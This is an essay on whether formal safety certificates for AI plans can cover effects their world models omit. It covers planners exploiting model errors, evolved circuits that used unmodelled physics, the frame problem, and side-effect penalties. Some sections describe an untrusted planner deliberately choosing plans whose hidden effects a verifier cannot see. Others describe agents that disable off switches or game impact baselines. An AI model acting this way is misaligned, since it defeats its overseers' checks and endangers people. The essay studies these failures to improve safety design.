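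In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured this effect in world models that learn to predict the results of actions from images. Their main planner, the cross-entropy method, tries 300 sequences of actions, keeps the 30 with the best predicted results, and samples new sequences similar to those. It repeats this 30 times. The researchers ran the plan from every round in a simulator to see whether it worked.

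In one task, an agent has to get through a door between two rooms. The planner's success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds and fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the model predicted better and better results. Seven of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner ended up failing 14% to 68% of the problems they had solved in an earlier round.

Tian and colleagues traced the errors in the door task to the training data. The images showed the agent moving two units for each unit of action, but the recorded positions showed it moving only one. The model therefore underestimated how far actions moved the agent. The planner had no information about the faulty records, but its search for good scores led it to exploit the error with actions that were too large. Correcting the positions and retraining raised the success rate from 39% to 82%.

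A limit on extreme actions would not catch every such plan. In a task where a robot arm moves a cube, Tian and colleagues restricted actions to the range in the training data, and the final plans still failed on 16% of the problems solved earlier. The model's own predictions were little help in telling failed plans from successful ones. The researchers got better results by training a separate small network to infer the actions from the predicted states, then penalising plans whose actions did not match the inferred ones. This raised success in the door task to 76% without retraining the model.

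The search method also matters. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, adjusted the actions step by step in whatever direction most improved the outcome the model predicted. In a maze task, the predicted distance to the goal shrank while the true distance did not. The cross-entropy method had almost no such gap, and when Tian and colleagues tested it on the same maze task, it lost none of the problems it had solved. The door results show that this robustness does not carry over to every task.

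A sound abstraction would rule out these failures, because they involve positions and distances that the models represent, but it would not rule out the buildup of carbon monoxide in the greenhouse, which is not modelled.

### Searching by real results

A search can also score each candidate by trying it in the real world. It can then exploit a variable that neither the searcher nor any model represents, because it favours candidates that score well in the trial, whatever the cause.

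Thompson (1997) reports a clear example in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*. He searched for a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz signal from a 10 kHz one, using a reconfigurable chip whose cells and connections a computer can set. The circuit could use 100 cells and had no clock or external parts for measuring time. Each signal cycle lasted about 100,000 times longer than a cell's response, and many people thought the task impossible.

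The search began with 50 random configurations, each 1,800 bits long. A computer loaded each one onto the real chip, played it ten half-second tones and scored it by the difference in average output voltage between the two frequencies. For each new generation, the computer copied the best configuration unchanged and produced 49 others by recombining and altering high-scoring ones. By around generation 4,100, the circuit worked without visible errors.

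To find out how the circuit worked, Thompson fixed cells at constant values and checked whether performance suffered. Only 32 cells mattered, and some of these had no connected path to the output. Fixing one of those severely damaged performance. He suggests that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling. A proof based on the chip's wiring diagram would have ruled out any effect on the output from these cells, because the diagram omits both kinds of influence.

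The circuit also relied on its surroundings. It worked across the 10-degree range of temperatures in which it had evolved, but made errors when a light bulb warmed the chip to 43°C or an open window cooled it to 23.5°C. Loading it onto another part of the same chip lowered its score by about 7%.

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a search that found a source of signals outside the circuit. Layzell wanted a circuit of ten transistors that would oscillate at 25 kHz without capacitors, the parts that normally set the timing. Random circuits almost never oscillate, so he also rewarded a strong output of any kind to get the search started. Ten of the 20 runs produced working oscillators.

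Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They appeared to be amplifying radio waves from nearby computers, and these signals were steady enough during each two-millisecond test to earn a high score. The tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial. Nobody had included a radio receiver in the design or radio waves in the scoring rule.

Other circuits also depended on the laboratory. One set worked only while an oscilloscope was plugged in, because it gave current a path to ground. Some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not have produced the radio, because the simulation's designer has to decide in advance which influences can reach the circuit.

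This kind of search could also defeat a certificate. Suppose the grower lets a program try different ways of closing the vents and keep whichever uses the least fuel on real nights. Closing them in a certain order might press the panels together more tightly than the model allows for. The program could find this order by comparing fuel use alone, without any information about air leaks or carbon monoxide. If the tighter fit halves the air exchange to 5 cubic metres an hour and cuts fuel to 0.9 kilograms, the steady concentration of carbon monoxide rises from 40 to 72.

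### A planner that knows more than the verifier

A capable AI system may know about parts of the world that the verifier's model omits. If it also has aims that its operators do not share, it could choose a plan because of an effect that the verifier cannot represent. The verifier would still certify the plan, and nothing in the certificate would distinguish it from one whose hidden effects were accidental.

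The (1 − ε)ⁿ bound would be a poor guide here, since the planner may have chosen the plan because the model is wrong about it. This is true even though the omitted effect would be improbable in a random plan.

Limiting the planner's knowledge to the verified model would prevent deliberate choices of this kind. But guaranteed safe AI is meant to make powerful, untrusted planners usable, and these will usually have learned from far more than that model.

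### Are most omitted variables harmless?

It is reasonable to think that a plan leaves most omitted variables alone and that most of the changes it does make are harmless. A heating plan leaves nearly everything outside the model unchanged, including who owns the greenhouse. Optimisation can also improve an omitted variable. If the vents were fixed half open and the planner could save fuel only by heating less, cutting fuel from 3 to 2 kilograms an hour would lower carbon monoxide from 11.4 to 7.6.

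Still, a plan can cause serious harm by changing just one omitted variable. If a model omits 1,000 variables and each has an independent 0.1% chance of causing serious harm, the chance that at least one does is 63%. Optimisation is also more likely to disturb some variables than others. People often use resources to keep something safe, as when they ventilate a room or maintain a machine. A planner that counts the resources used but not the benefit will tend to cut these precautions.

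Experiments with learned models give the reply some support. In the other six of Tian and colleagues' 13 combinations, the final plans failed on at most 8% of the problems solved earlier, and in two of the six they failed on none. Better data can also help. In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) let robots handle objects without supervision so that their video model would learn from failed grasps and collisions as well as successes. Training robots inside this model improved their real-world success rate by up to 65%. But these experiments measured only success at a task, so they would not have counted harm to anything outside it.

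Work on *Goodhart's law*, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, gives a more general answer. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a plan's score M as G + ξ, where G is the plan's true value and ξ is the discrepancy between the two. If large discrepancies are rare enough, a very high score still usually means a good plan. If discrepancies follow a power law with a thicker tail than G's, the highest scores tend to come from the discrepancy, and among the plans with those scores, a higher score goes with a lower true value.

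*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, where further optimisation becomes useless, from a strong form, where it does harm. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the assumption that the goal G is independent of ξ, the discrepancy between the goal and its proxy. They find that dependence does not change the kind of effect when both have thin tails, but they give an example with a thick-tailed discrepancy where over-optimisation occurs.

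Whether omissions are mostly harmless therefore depends on the worst discrepancies a planner can reach, and the average is a poor guide to those. A planner that controls only a heater and some vents can do limited damage, but one with many more possible actions can probably reach much larger discrepancies. Nobody can measure the most extreme discrepancies for variables that the model omits.

The forum post *AGI is likely to be cautious* objects to Russell's remark on different grounds, arguing that an intelligent agent would know its model was incomplete and would therefore avoid extreme or irreversible actions. One commenter replied that the agent's need for information could itself lead to extreme actions, and another gave the example of taking over much of the Earth's resources to build a better telescope. The caution would also protect only what the agent values. A greenhouse planner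 that feared the burner might go out could leave the vents open to v = 0.1, which would happen to halve the carbon monoxide. If it were sure the burner would stay lit, it would have no reason to open them.

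## Must a plan leave everything unchanged, or only what matters?

No physical plan can meet a literal requirement to change nothing except what its goal calls for, though such a requirement would be an obvious safeguard against harm through variables the plan's model omits. A 70 kg worker standing two metres from a plant exerts a gravitational pull on it about a ten-billionth as strong as the Earth's. When the worker walks away, the pull on every leaf in the greenhouse changes. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, notes that every action influences many events in its future light cone, the part of space and time that a signal from the action could reach.

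Computer memory avoids this problem by design. The voltage in a memory cell fluctuates constantly, but the circuit reads any voltage within a certain range as a 1, so a small disturbance doesn't change the stored value. The air in a greenhouse has no such ranges, so someone has to decide how large a change must be to count.

### Fridgeons and grue

What counts as a change also depends on which properties we list. The philosopher Jerry Fodor showed this in 1987 with an invented property. A particle is a *fridgeon* exactly when Fodor's fridge is on. Switching on the fridge therefore turns every particle in the universe into a fridgeon.

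Fodor was attacking the usual justification for inertia, that most things stay the same when someone acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that some actions, such as detonating a bomb, clearly change most things nearby. Fridgeons raise a deeper difficulty, because we can't say whether most things stay the same until we have a list of properties to count. Suppose a model of a kitchen has 1,000 properties, and switching on the fridge changes three of them. If we add a fridgeon property for each of a million dust particles, the same action changes 99.9% of the properties. If we then add a billion properties that never change, the figure drops to 0.1%.

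The encyclopedia compares fridgeons to *grue*, a property that Nelson Goodman invented to raise a puzzle about induction. Before some future time t, grue things are the green ones, and after t they are the blue ones. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore seems to support "all emeralds are grue" as strongly as "all emeralds are green", although the two predict different colours after t.

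Inertia, the rule that things stay the same, also gives conflicting predictions when applied to properties like grue, and it provides no way to choose between them. Call an object *bleenish* if it is blue and indoors, or green and outdoors. In the painting example, the newly painted object A is both blue and bleenish while it is in the house. If inertia preserves its colour, A is still blue in the garden, but if inertia preserves its bleenishness, A turns green on the way out.

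Murray Shanahan, a researcher in logic-based AI, replied in 1997 that fridgeons are easy to represent. A single axiom can cover all of them, for example:

Fridgeon(x, s) ≡ Particle(x) ∧ On(Fridge, s)

The modeller only has to describe how actions affect the fridge, and every change in the fridgeons follows. So fridgeons do not make the axioms longer, but this does not settle whether a plan should preserve them. If plans had to preserve them, nobody could certify a plan that switched off the fridge.

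Sperber and Wilson (1996), in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, explain that people have no use for the concept of a fridgeon because nothing further follows from knowing that a particle is one. If we learn that some food is refrigerated, we can infer that it will keep longer and taste different, because we have a causal theory of refrigeration. The lack of consequences is a good reason to leave fridgeons out of a model, but it is less helpful in deciding what to protect. Carbon monoxide barely affects the temperature, humidity or fuel in the greenhouse, and it belongs on the list only because people breathe the air.

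### Dennett's three robots

Having the planner check every consequence of its plan doesn't remove the need to choose properties. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Cognitive Wheels*, tells a story about three robots to show why. Each robot has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb in it. The battery and the bomb are on the same wagon.

The first robot, R1, pulls the wagon out of the room. It has stored the fact that the bomb is on the wagon but does not infer that the bomb will come out too. Its designers therefore build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans before acting. R1D1 proves that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The bomb explodes while R1D1 is proving that the wheels will turn more times than the wagon has wheels. The designers then teach R2D1 to tell relevant implications from irrelevant ones. R2D1 sits outside the room,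 adding thousands of irrelevant implications to a list of things to ignore, until the bomb goes off.

R1D1's task has no end because any fact can be combined with any other. After comparing the number of turns the wheels make with the number of wheels, it could compare it with the number of windows. Labelling implications doesn't shorten the task, because R2D1 has to derive each one first. Dennett quotes the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's explanation that adding axioms to a deductive system can only add conclusions. Axioms about relevance therefore leave all the unwanted theorems in place and add more theorems about their irrelevance.

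Better knowledge of the world would not solve the problem of deciding which effects of a plan matter. Dennett imagines that his robot R1D1 has the correct probability of every effect, such as 0.7864 that the wheels make an audible noise and 0.997 that the bomb stays on the wagon. The robot would still have to find the one probability that matters.

R1 makes the opposite mistake. Dennett connects its failure to the STRIPS rule that an action changes only what its definition mentions, and quotes the ecologist Garrett Hardin's remark that "you don't do just one thing".

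A verifier has an easier task than these robots if its specification states what to protect. Suppose the specification requires that the robot not be near the bomb when it explodes. The verifier can work backwards from the bomb's position to whatever could move the bomb, which leads to the wagon, without considering the walls. But this only works if the model includes the rule that things on a wagon move with it.

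### Could anything be relevant?

Fodor doubted that anyone could set limits in advance on what is relevant. He started from science, where evidence for a hypothesis can come from any field. *The role of the frame problem in Fodor's modularity thesis* (Dietrich and Fields, 1995) quotes his slogan that "our botany constrains our astronomy". Fodor thought the same was true of everyday beliefs, so that any fact might bear on what an action will change. The greenhouse fits his description, since whether to shut a vent to save fuel depends on the fact that carbon monoxide displaces oxygen in human blood.

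Relevance also depends on the purpose of the action. When the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's robot takes its cup out of the cupboard to make tea, the relevant effect is that it can now fill the cup. If it is cleaning the cupboard, the relevant effect is that the shelf under the cup is exposed. A programmer could list the relevant facts for each context, but the robot would then need to know which facts reveal the context it is in. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that this leads to an infinite regress.

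The difficulty is realising what to search for, not searching a large memory quickly. A search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but someone first has to realise that the two are worth searching for.

The usual answer to Fodor comes from *bounded rationality*, the idea that a rational thinker must make good use of limited time and effort. Sperber and Wilson give the example of choosing dinner for Granny. You settle on osso bucco, a veal dish, because she likes Italian food and raves about a restaurant that specialises in it. You don't remember that she once said good veal is impossible to find. They argue that people never consider all the relevant evidence they have, and that it would be a mistake to try. It is better to start with whatever comes to mind most easily and stop when more thought would bring too little benefit. This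 usually works because evolution and learning have made useful information come to mind easily.

Others reject Fodor's standard as impossible to meet. Dietrich and Fields argue that no computer could meet it, since the relevance of a fact often becomes clear only afterwards. *Frame Problems, Fodor's Challenge, and Practical Reason* likewise argues for replacing it with a norm of rationality that can be met. According to the encyclopedia, Fodor replies that human limits do not explain how people decide where to stop.

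Bounded rationality is a good defence of how people think, including someone who overlooks Granny's remark about veal, but it is a weaker defence of a certificate. A disappointing dinner does little harm, and Granny can complain. The greenhouse modeller also stopped at a sensible point, after including temperature, humidity and fuel, but the verifier cannot revisit the decision to leave out everything else.

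According to Lormand, the AI researchers Drew McDermott and Pat Hayes protested that the philosophers' worries had no connection with the original frame problem. They have a point, since Reiter's axioms work for a fixed list of fluents. But anyone who writes a safety specification has to choose that list, which raises Fodor's question.

### A set of properties, a tolerance and a baseline

A claim that a plan has no other effects can be true and useful if it takes this form:

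For every property p in K, |p(plan) − p(baseline)| ≤ τₚ

K is a chosen set of properties, which can leave out fridgeons. The tolerance τₚ is the largest acceptable change in p, so a worker's gravitational pull no longer counts. The baseline is the course of events we compare the plan with, and we need one because the world changes by itself. If the air outside cools from 8°C to 2°C overnight, the heating plan did not cause the drop, and a comparison with the same night without the plan would show almost no difference in the outside temperature.

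A tolerance that is harmless for one plan may be dangerous when many plans use it. If 100 heaters share a large hall and each heater's certificate allows it to add 1 milligram of carbon monoxide per cubic metre, together they could add 100 milligrams per cubic metre.

### The deontic sufficiency hypothesis

Going through everything a plan might affect is a slow way to choose K. Dalrymple proposed starting with a few things that the system must not damage by any means. Writing as davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, he put forward the *deontic sufficiency hypothesis* in December 2022. ("Deontic" means "concerning duties".) The hypothesis is that there exists a set of features of finite trajectories in the world model, meaning possible histories of limited length, such that:

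- Humans can understand the features.
- Each feature takes values in (−∞, 0], so its highest possible value is 0.
- If all the features are near 0, we can be reasonably confident that existential safety is highly probable.
- Bringing all the features to 0 is feasible with high probability, using scientifically accessible technologies.

Existential safety here means that humanity avoids extinction and comparable disasters. A feature for the greenhouse could work the same way on a small scale:

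φ = min(0, 30 − highest concentration of carbon monoxide)

In the earlier calculation, the steady concentration was 40 milligrams per cubic metre when the vents were shut and 19.3 when they were a tenth open. If each figure is the highest of the night, φ is −10 in the first case and 0 in the second.

The hypothesis does not require a complete account of human values. Dalrymple was looking for a property weak enough to follow from all the principles people would endorse on reflection, but strong enough to imply that the AI does not kill everyone. He has compared this to protecting your hearing at a concert, which you can do without understanding music by keeping the sound below 80 decibels.

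In March 2024 davidad added a note that his thesis for ARIA had made most of the post outdated, but the hypothesis is still the clearest statement of what a short list of protected things would have to achieve.

### Boundaries of persons

Davidad's optimism came largely from work by Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant on formalising *boundaries*. A boundary is an approximate causal separation between two regions, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, a garden fence, a firewall or a national border. An AI system would have a duty not to violate people's boundaries, and such prohibitions would make up most of its safety specification.

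Dalrymple accepts that this would leave out a lot. He expects it to cover deaths from violence and pandemics but not from cancer. A knife or a virus enters the body from outside, whereas a tumour grows inside the boundary, and treating it would conflict with leaving the boundary intact.

He suggests using *Markov blankets* to express boundaries mathematically. Let I be the state of a person's insides, E the state of the environment, and B the state of the boundary between them. B is a Markov blanket if

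P(I, E | B) = P(I | B) × P(E | B)

In words, once we know the state of the boundary, the environment gives us no further information about the person's insides.

This equation can help locate a boundary, but it does not distinguish harmful crossings from harmless ones. Suppose B includes the air in a worker's lungs. Carbon monoxide from the burner reaches the blood only through that air, so the equation can hold while the gas kills the worker. Oxygen, food and speech also cross the boundary. The specification therefore has to state which crossings it forbids, or which conditions inside the body it protects, such as the blood's oxygen level.

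Defenders of the boundaries proposal say that a surgeon who cuts through a patient's skin does not violate a boundary if the patient has consented. A verifier could apply this exception only if the world model represented what the patient had consented to.

### Harm compared with doing nothing

If H is a harmful outcome, one way to write the limit that Ammann describes in ARIA's 2026 thesis, on the probability of harm relative to doing nothing, is:

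P(H | plan) − P(H | doing nothing) ≤ δ

A similar idea appears in a footnote to davidad's 2022 post. For an initial period, while the AI built large-scale infrastructure, the specification would score only the difference the AI's own actions made to the features.

D'Alessandro points out that virtually every act has some chance of causing serious harm, so a system forbidden to take any such chance could not act at all. A fixed limit on the total probability of harm can have the same result. Suppose workers face a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious injury each night, whatever the heating system does. A limit of 1 in a million would reject every plan, including leaving the heater off. If δ is 1 in a million, the specification rejects only plans that raise the existing risk by more than that.

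Someone still has to choose the value of δ, and D'Alessandro notes that critics can call any such threshold too high or too low. Ammann treats this as a social question and wants the people affected to deliberate over which risks are acceptable. D'Alessandro also objects that a threshold gives no reason to prefer the lesser of two forbidden outcomes. A system forced to choose between causing a thousand deaths and causing human extinction would need another rule.

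The definition of H matters as much as δ. Suppose H is "either the crop freezes or the gas poisons a worker", and on a cold night the crop has a 90% chance of freezing without heat. A plan that reduced this to 1% but had an independent 50% chance of poisoning a worker would give H a probability of 50.5%. That is well below 90%, so the plan would pass. To prevent this, the specification needs a separate limit for each kind of harm.

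Even with separate limits, the formula compares overall probabilities, not individual events. Suppose the chance of a road accident near the greenhouse is 1% a night, and the plan requires a fuel delivery that slightly shifts the timing of traffic. The chance of an accident is still 1%, so the difference is zero. But if accidents with and without the delivery are independent, there is a 0.99% chance (0.01 × 0.99) of an accident that would not have happened without the delivery.

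A specification that limited newly caused accidents to 1 in a million would reject this plan, along with nearly every other. D'Alessandro discusses a philosophical version of this problem, the *paralysis argument* of Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill. Everyday actions slightly change when people conceive children, which changes who will exist. Anyone who acts therefore helps cause all the harms that those people suffer and inflict. If causing harm is much worse than allowing it, and benefits count for much less than harms, we should do as little as possible. Comparing overall probabilities avoids this conclusion, but it lets a plan cause some harms as long as it prevents equally many of the same kind.

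### Are a few duties enough?

Some critics doubt that any finite set of duties could ensure humanity's survival. Suppose an AI system runs the whole economy until people forget how to run it themselves, then stops maintaining the machines that keep them alive. Everyone could die without the system crossing anyone's boundary. Comparing the outcome with what would happen if the system did nothing would not help at that point, because the system kills them by doing nothing.

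One reply is that the system had in effect promised its support, so withdrawing it would be a kind of theft and count as a violation. This requires a model that includes promises. Davidad's own version would handle the case more directly, since he also wanted the specification to guarantee a minimum of good things, such as enough resources for everyone to have at least their previous standard of living. This would cover the abandoned economy, but only because someone had thought to add that guarantee.

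A list that mentions only harms has another gap. D'Alessandro warns that if avoiding harm matters far more than providing benefits, the safest outcome may be that nobody exists to cause harm. The deontic sufficiency hypothesis excludes such a list by definition, because features that stay at 0 when everyone is dead do not imply existential safety. But it is hard to recognise a bad list before a planner starts optimising within it.

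Harm itself is also hard to define. D'Alessandro calls an AI system safe if it does not "unduly" harm people, leaves the meaning of that word to others, and concentrates on disasters, such as extinction, that anyone would count as harm. Similarly, a short list needs to limit what could kill the workers, but it doesn't have to settle whether a chilly greenhouse harms them.

davidad argues against relying on human judgement of each plan because it is inconsistent, both between people and in the same person over time. He adds that laws have done much to reduce bad outcomes by defining them in increasingly formal terms. Law is an encouraging precedent, but a verifier can't reinterpret its formula when an unforeseen case arises, as a court can with a statute.

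### Everything that could reach a protected thing

Shortening the list of protected things does not shorten the list of things that could harm them. In logical terms, a modeller who protects only the workers' health needs a closure axiom for that one fluent instead of 1,000. But the axiom has to include every possible cause of harm:

If a worker is well before an action and injured after it, the action released a toxic gas, or started a fire, or dropped a vent panel, or …

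In the painting example, the closure axiom for colour needed to list only one cause of change. Far more things can change a person's health, so the completeness assumption is much harder to justify.

Davidad recognised this dependence on the model, and paired his hypothesis with a *scientific sufficiency hypothesis*. It holds that developers can feasibly train a world model that a group of humans can fully understand, and that captures enough of the critical dynamics, accurately enough, for its purpose. He expected the work to consist mostly of consolidating known science. However, a model can omit well-known facts, as the greenhouse model omits the toxicity of carbon monoxide.

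Comparing a plan with doing nothing does reduce what the model has to contain. Let M be harm that arrives by a route in the model, and U harm that arrives only by routes the model omits. The added risk is then

[P(M | plan) − P(M | nothing)] + [P(U | plan) − P(U | nothing)]

The certificate limits only the first bracket. If the model omits lightning, and the plan doesn't change a worker's chance of being struck, the omission adds nothing to the second bracket. The modeller can therefore leave out any danger that the plan does not affect. But if the model omits carbon monoxide, the second bracket includes the whole increase in the risk of poisoning from running the heater with the vents shut.

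A short list also gives auditors a better question. Someone who asks how the plan could injure a worker is more likely to think of the exhaust than someone who asks what else might change. Still, a commenter on davidad's post noted that anything capable of finding a suitable plan puts adversarial pressure on the theorem, so the auditors would need to anticipate routes to harm that a powerful planner might find.

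## Can side effects be penalised without being listed?

An *impact measure* is a single number for how much a plan changes the world, whatever the changes are. A system that pursued its goal minus a penalty on this number would avoid needless changes without anyone listing them, which could spare auditors from having to anticipate every route to harm. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write the system's reward at step t as

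R(sₜ) − λ · d(sₜ, bₜ)

Here sₜ is the state of the world, R is the reward the designers wrote for the task, and bₜ is a baseline state. The function d measures how much the two states differ, and λ sets how much that difference counts.

Lindner and colleagues trace the need for such a penalty to the frame problem. Designers can usually anticipate what a task requires, but they would also have to specify everything the system should leave alone. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, call this the "do nothing else" part of a task. Penalising all change is a crude substitute for listing everything that should stay the same. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) suggests that it should help because our surroundings already suit us fairly well, so a random change is more likely to be very bad than very good.

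### Low impact over billions of variables

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give an AI the utility function

U = u − μR

Here u is the reward for a goal such as filtering spam, R is the penalty for impact, and μ is the weight given to that penalty. u has an upper limit but R does not, so no amount of success at the task can outweigh unlimited impact.

R compares the world in which the AI is on, X, with the world in which it never came on, ¬X. Any physical difference between the two spreads for ever, so Armstrong and Levinstein compare only a set of chosen variables. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io, and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If V stands for the values of all the chosen variables, one version of the penalty is

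R = max over v of |P(V = v | X) − P(V = v | ¬X)|

They expect to need millions or billions of variables for a superintelligent AI. That is still a list, but nobody has to know which entries matter. They hope an AI could not gain great power without disturbing some of the variables.

Because R is computed from probabilities, it doesn't count effects the AI could not have predicted. If the AI's choice of breakfast for a fickle voter unpredictably decides a close election, R stays low.

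As written, the maximum can also be tiny when the AI changes everything. Suppose the world without the AI would end in one of a million equally likely combinations of values, and the world with it would end in one of a million entirely different combinations, also equally likely. Each probability changes by one in a million, so R is 0.000001. Adding up the differences would avoid this, and Armstrong and Levinstein allow for "softer" versions of the maximum.

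Choosing μ is harder. The designers could start with a value so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the AI might still do nothing after a million small reductions, and the next might skip the safe range. There may not be a safe range, since the mere news that an AI had acted could affect economic policy or later research.

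One proposed workaround uses two AIs to aim a laser at an approaching asteroid. Each computes one coordinate and counts its impact only in worlds where the other AI is off. In those worlds the laser misses, so each AI has little impact by its own measure. In reality both are on, so the laser hits.

An omitted variable affects R only if it is linked to one of the chosen variables. An AI that takes over the world would plausibly change some of the chosen variables, but poisoning a greenhouse worker would not alter one such as the rotation of Io. The AI also calculates R from its own predictions. If its model does not include carbon monoxide, it will predict no difference in the worker's health, even if health is one of the chosen variables.

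### Lost states and lost goals

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure impact by what the system can no longer bring about. They first define how easily it can get from state x to state y:

reach(x, y) = max over π of E[γ^N]

N is the number of steps the journey takes under policy π, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1 that makes slow journeys count for less. If γ is 1, reach(x, y) is simply the probability of ever getting there. *Relative reachability* is then the average loss over the set S of all states:

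d(s, s′) = (1/|S|) Σ over y of max(reach(s′, y) − reach(s, y), 0)

Here s is the current state and s′ is the baseline. An older method checked only whether the system could still get back from s to s′. Under that rule, breaking one vase already incurs the full penalty, so breaking a hundred more adds no further penalty.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, count goals instead of states. Their method is called *attainable utility preservation*. The designer supplies some auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. For the i-th of them, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the system could collect by taking action a in state s and pursuing that goal from then on. If ∅ means doing nothing, then:

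- Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|
- Scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)
- New reward = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

The designer doesn't need to include the goal people care about. Turner and colleagues reason that an action that spoils many goals probably spoils that one too, so a system that keeps arbitrary goals attainable will often keep it attainable as well.

A room with two rows and three columns shows how the two measures differ. A robot starts at the bottom left and has to reach the bottom right. A vase on the square between them breaks if the robot enters that square. The direct route takes two moves, and the detour along the top row takes four.

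A state consists of the robot's square and the condition of the vase. The robot can be on any of five squares while the vase is whole and any of six once it is broken, which makes 11 states. While the vase is whole, the robot can reach all 11, because it can still break the vase. After breaking it, the robot can reach only six. If γ is 1 and the baseline is standing still for one step, walking into the vase has a relative reachability penalty of 5/11, or about 0.45, and taking the detour has a penalty of zero.

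An example of attainable utility uses three goals: reaching the top left square, finishing with a whole vase, and standing on the vase's square. Qᵢ is 1 if goal i is still attainable and 0 if not. Standing still gives values of 1, 1 and 1, while walking into the vase gives 1, 0 and 1. The penalty is 1 and the scale is 3, so the scaled penalty is 1/3.

Now suppose the vase is wobbling and will fall unless the robot steadies it at once. Standing still would leave six states reachable, while steadying the vase would leave all 11. Relative reachability penalises only losses, so it gives the rescue no penalty. Attainable utility preservation penalises every change, so the second goal's rise from 0 to 1 gives a penalty of 1, and the scale is now only 2.

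| Action | Relative reachability | Attainable utility (scaled) |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the detour | 0 | 0 |
| Walks into the vase | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Steadies the falling vase | 0 | 0.50 |

By the second measure, saving the vase has more impact than breaking it. Turner and colleagues accept a penalty on gains in ability because a robot that disables its off switch can do far more than one that is off. A measure that ignored such gains would not penalise disabling the switch.

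### The choice of baseline

Both measures need a baseline, and researchers have tried three main ones. Each can give the system a reason to do something its designers do not want.

| Baseline | Compares the world with | Failure | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | the world when the system began | prevents natural change | a robot takes a dish off a sushi belt so that a diner cannot eat it |
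| Inaction from the start | the world if the system had never acted | undoes the wanted result | a robot rescues a vase from a conveyor belt, then puts it back to break |
| Inaction at each step | the world if the system had skipped its last action | misses delayed effects | a robot puts a vase on the belt, and it breaks some steps later |

The robot in the second row puts the vase back because the vase breaks in the baseline. While the vase stays whole, the world differs from the baseline and the robot incurs a penalty at every step. The greenhouse could have the same problem. The crop would freeze without heating, so a living crop is a deviation from the baseline. After collecting its reward for a warm night, a planner could reduce its penalty by opening the vents at dawn and letting the crop freeze.

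Comparing one step at a time removes this incentive, because the robot is penalised for each action only once. But by the time a vase on the belt breaks, the baseline already includes the vase moving towards the end of the belt, so the break adds no penalty. Both research groups therefore compare what would happen if the system acted and then did nothing for several steps with what would happen if it did nothing from the start.

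Turner and colleagues show how much this matters with a robot that someone will switch off in two steps unless it disables the switch. One auxiliary goal gives 1 point for every step the robot stays on. With a discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch now is worth 250 points and waiting one step before disabling it is worth 249, so the penalty for disabling it now is only 1. If the waiting robot instead keeps doing nothing, it is off two steps later and stops earning points, which makes the penalty close to 250.

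Krakovna and colleagues tested the baselines by training a simple learning program for 10,000 episodes in small grid worlds. They scored its behaviour from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (ideal) and averaged the scores over 20 runs. In the sushi world, the program scored 0.8 without a penalty, but adding either of the two measures with the starting state as baseline lowered the score to 0. In the vase world, it scored 0.98 without a penalty and 0 with relative reachability when the baseline was inaction from the start and γ was below 1. In a third world, where the shortest path pushed a box irretrievably into a corner, both measures raised the score from 0 to nearly 1.

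These scores make the penalties look somewhat better than they are. For each penalty, the researchers tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that scored best on a measure that already counted the side effect. Designers who didn't know which side effects to look for couldn't choose the weight this way.

Turner and colleagues tested their full method in five worlds, and it reached the best outcome in all of them. The agent left a crate where it could still be moved, avoided a person, left the off switch alone, kept a rescued vase safe, and did not block a pallet on its way to someone. An ordinary learner failed the first three tests. Relative reachability, with inaction from the start as its baseline, failed the off-switch and vase tests. Turner and colleagues expect that it would pass all five if it used their baseline and penalised gains as well as losses. They normally used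 30 random auxiliary goals, but five were enough.

No baseline has solved the problem completely. Lindner and colleagues describe a robot that opens the front door to go shopping. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. When the baseline is inaction at each step, the robot is penalised for the broken vase as it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards, so it has no incentive to close it.

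Doing nothing can also be dangerous. A system driving on a winding road will crash if it does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues point out that it would incur no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash in the do-nothing baseline would spill the coffee too. Likewise, a greenhouse planner could damage the crop on a freezing night without penalty if the crop would have died anyway.

### A list of permitted changes

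In *Worrying about the Vase*, written under the name TurnTrout, Turner had earlier suggested *whitelisting*, which means listing the changes a system may make and penalising all others. The system estimates the probability that each object around it belongs to each class. It is penalised in proportion to how much probability its action moves from one class to another, say from "vase" to "shards", unless that change is on the list. In 100 randomly generated grid worlds, a learner with a whitelist broke nothing, while an ordinary learner broke more than 80 vases.

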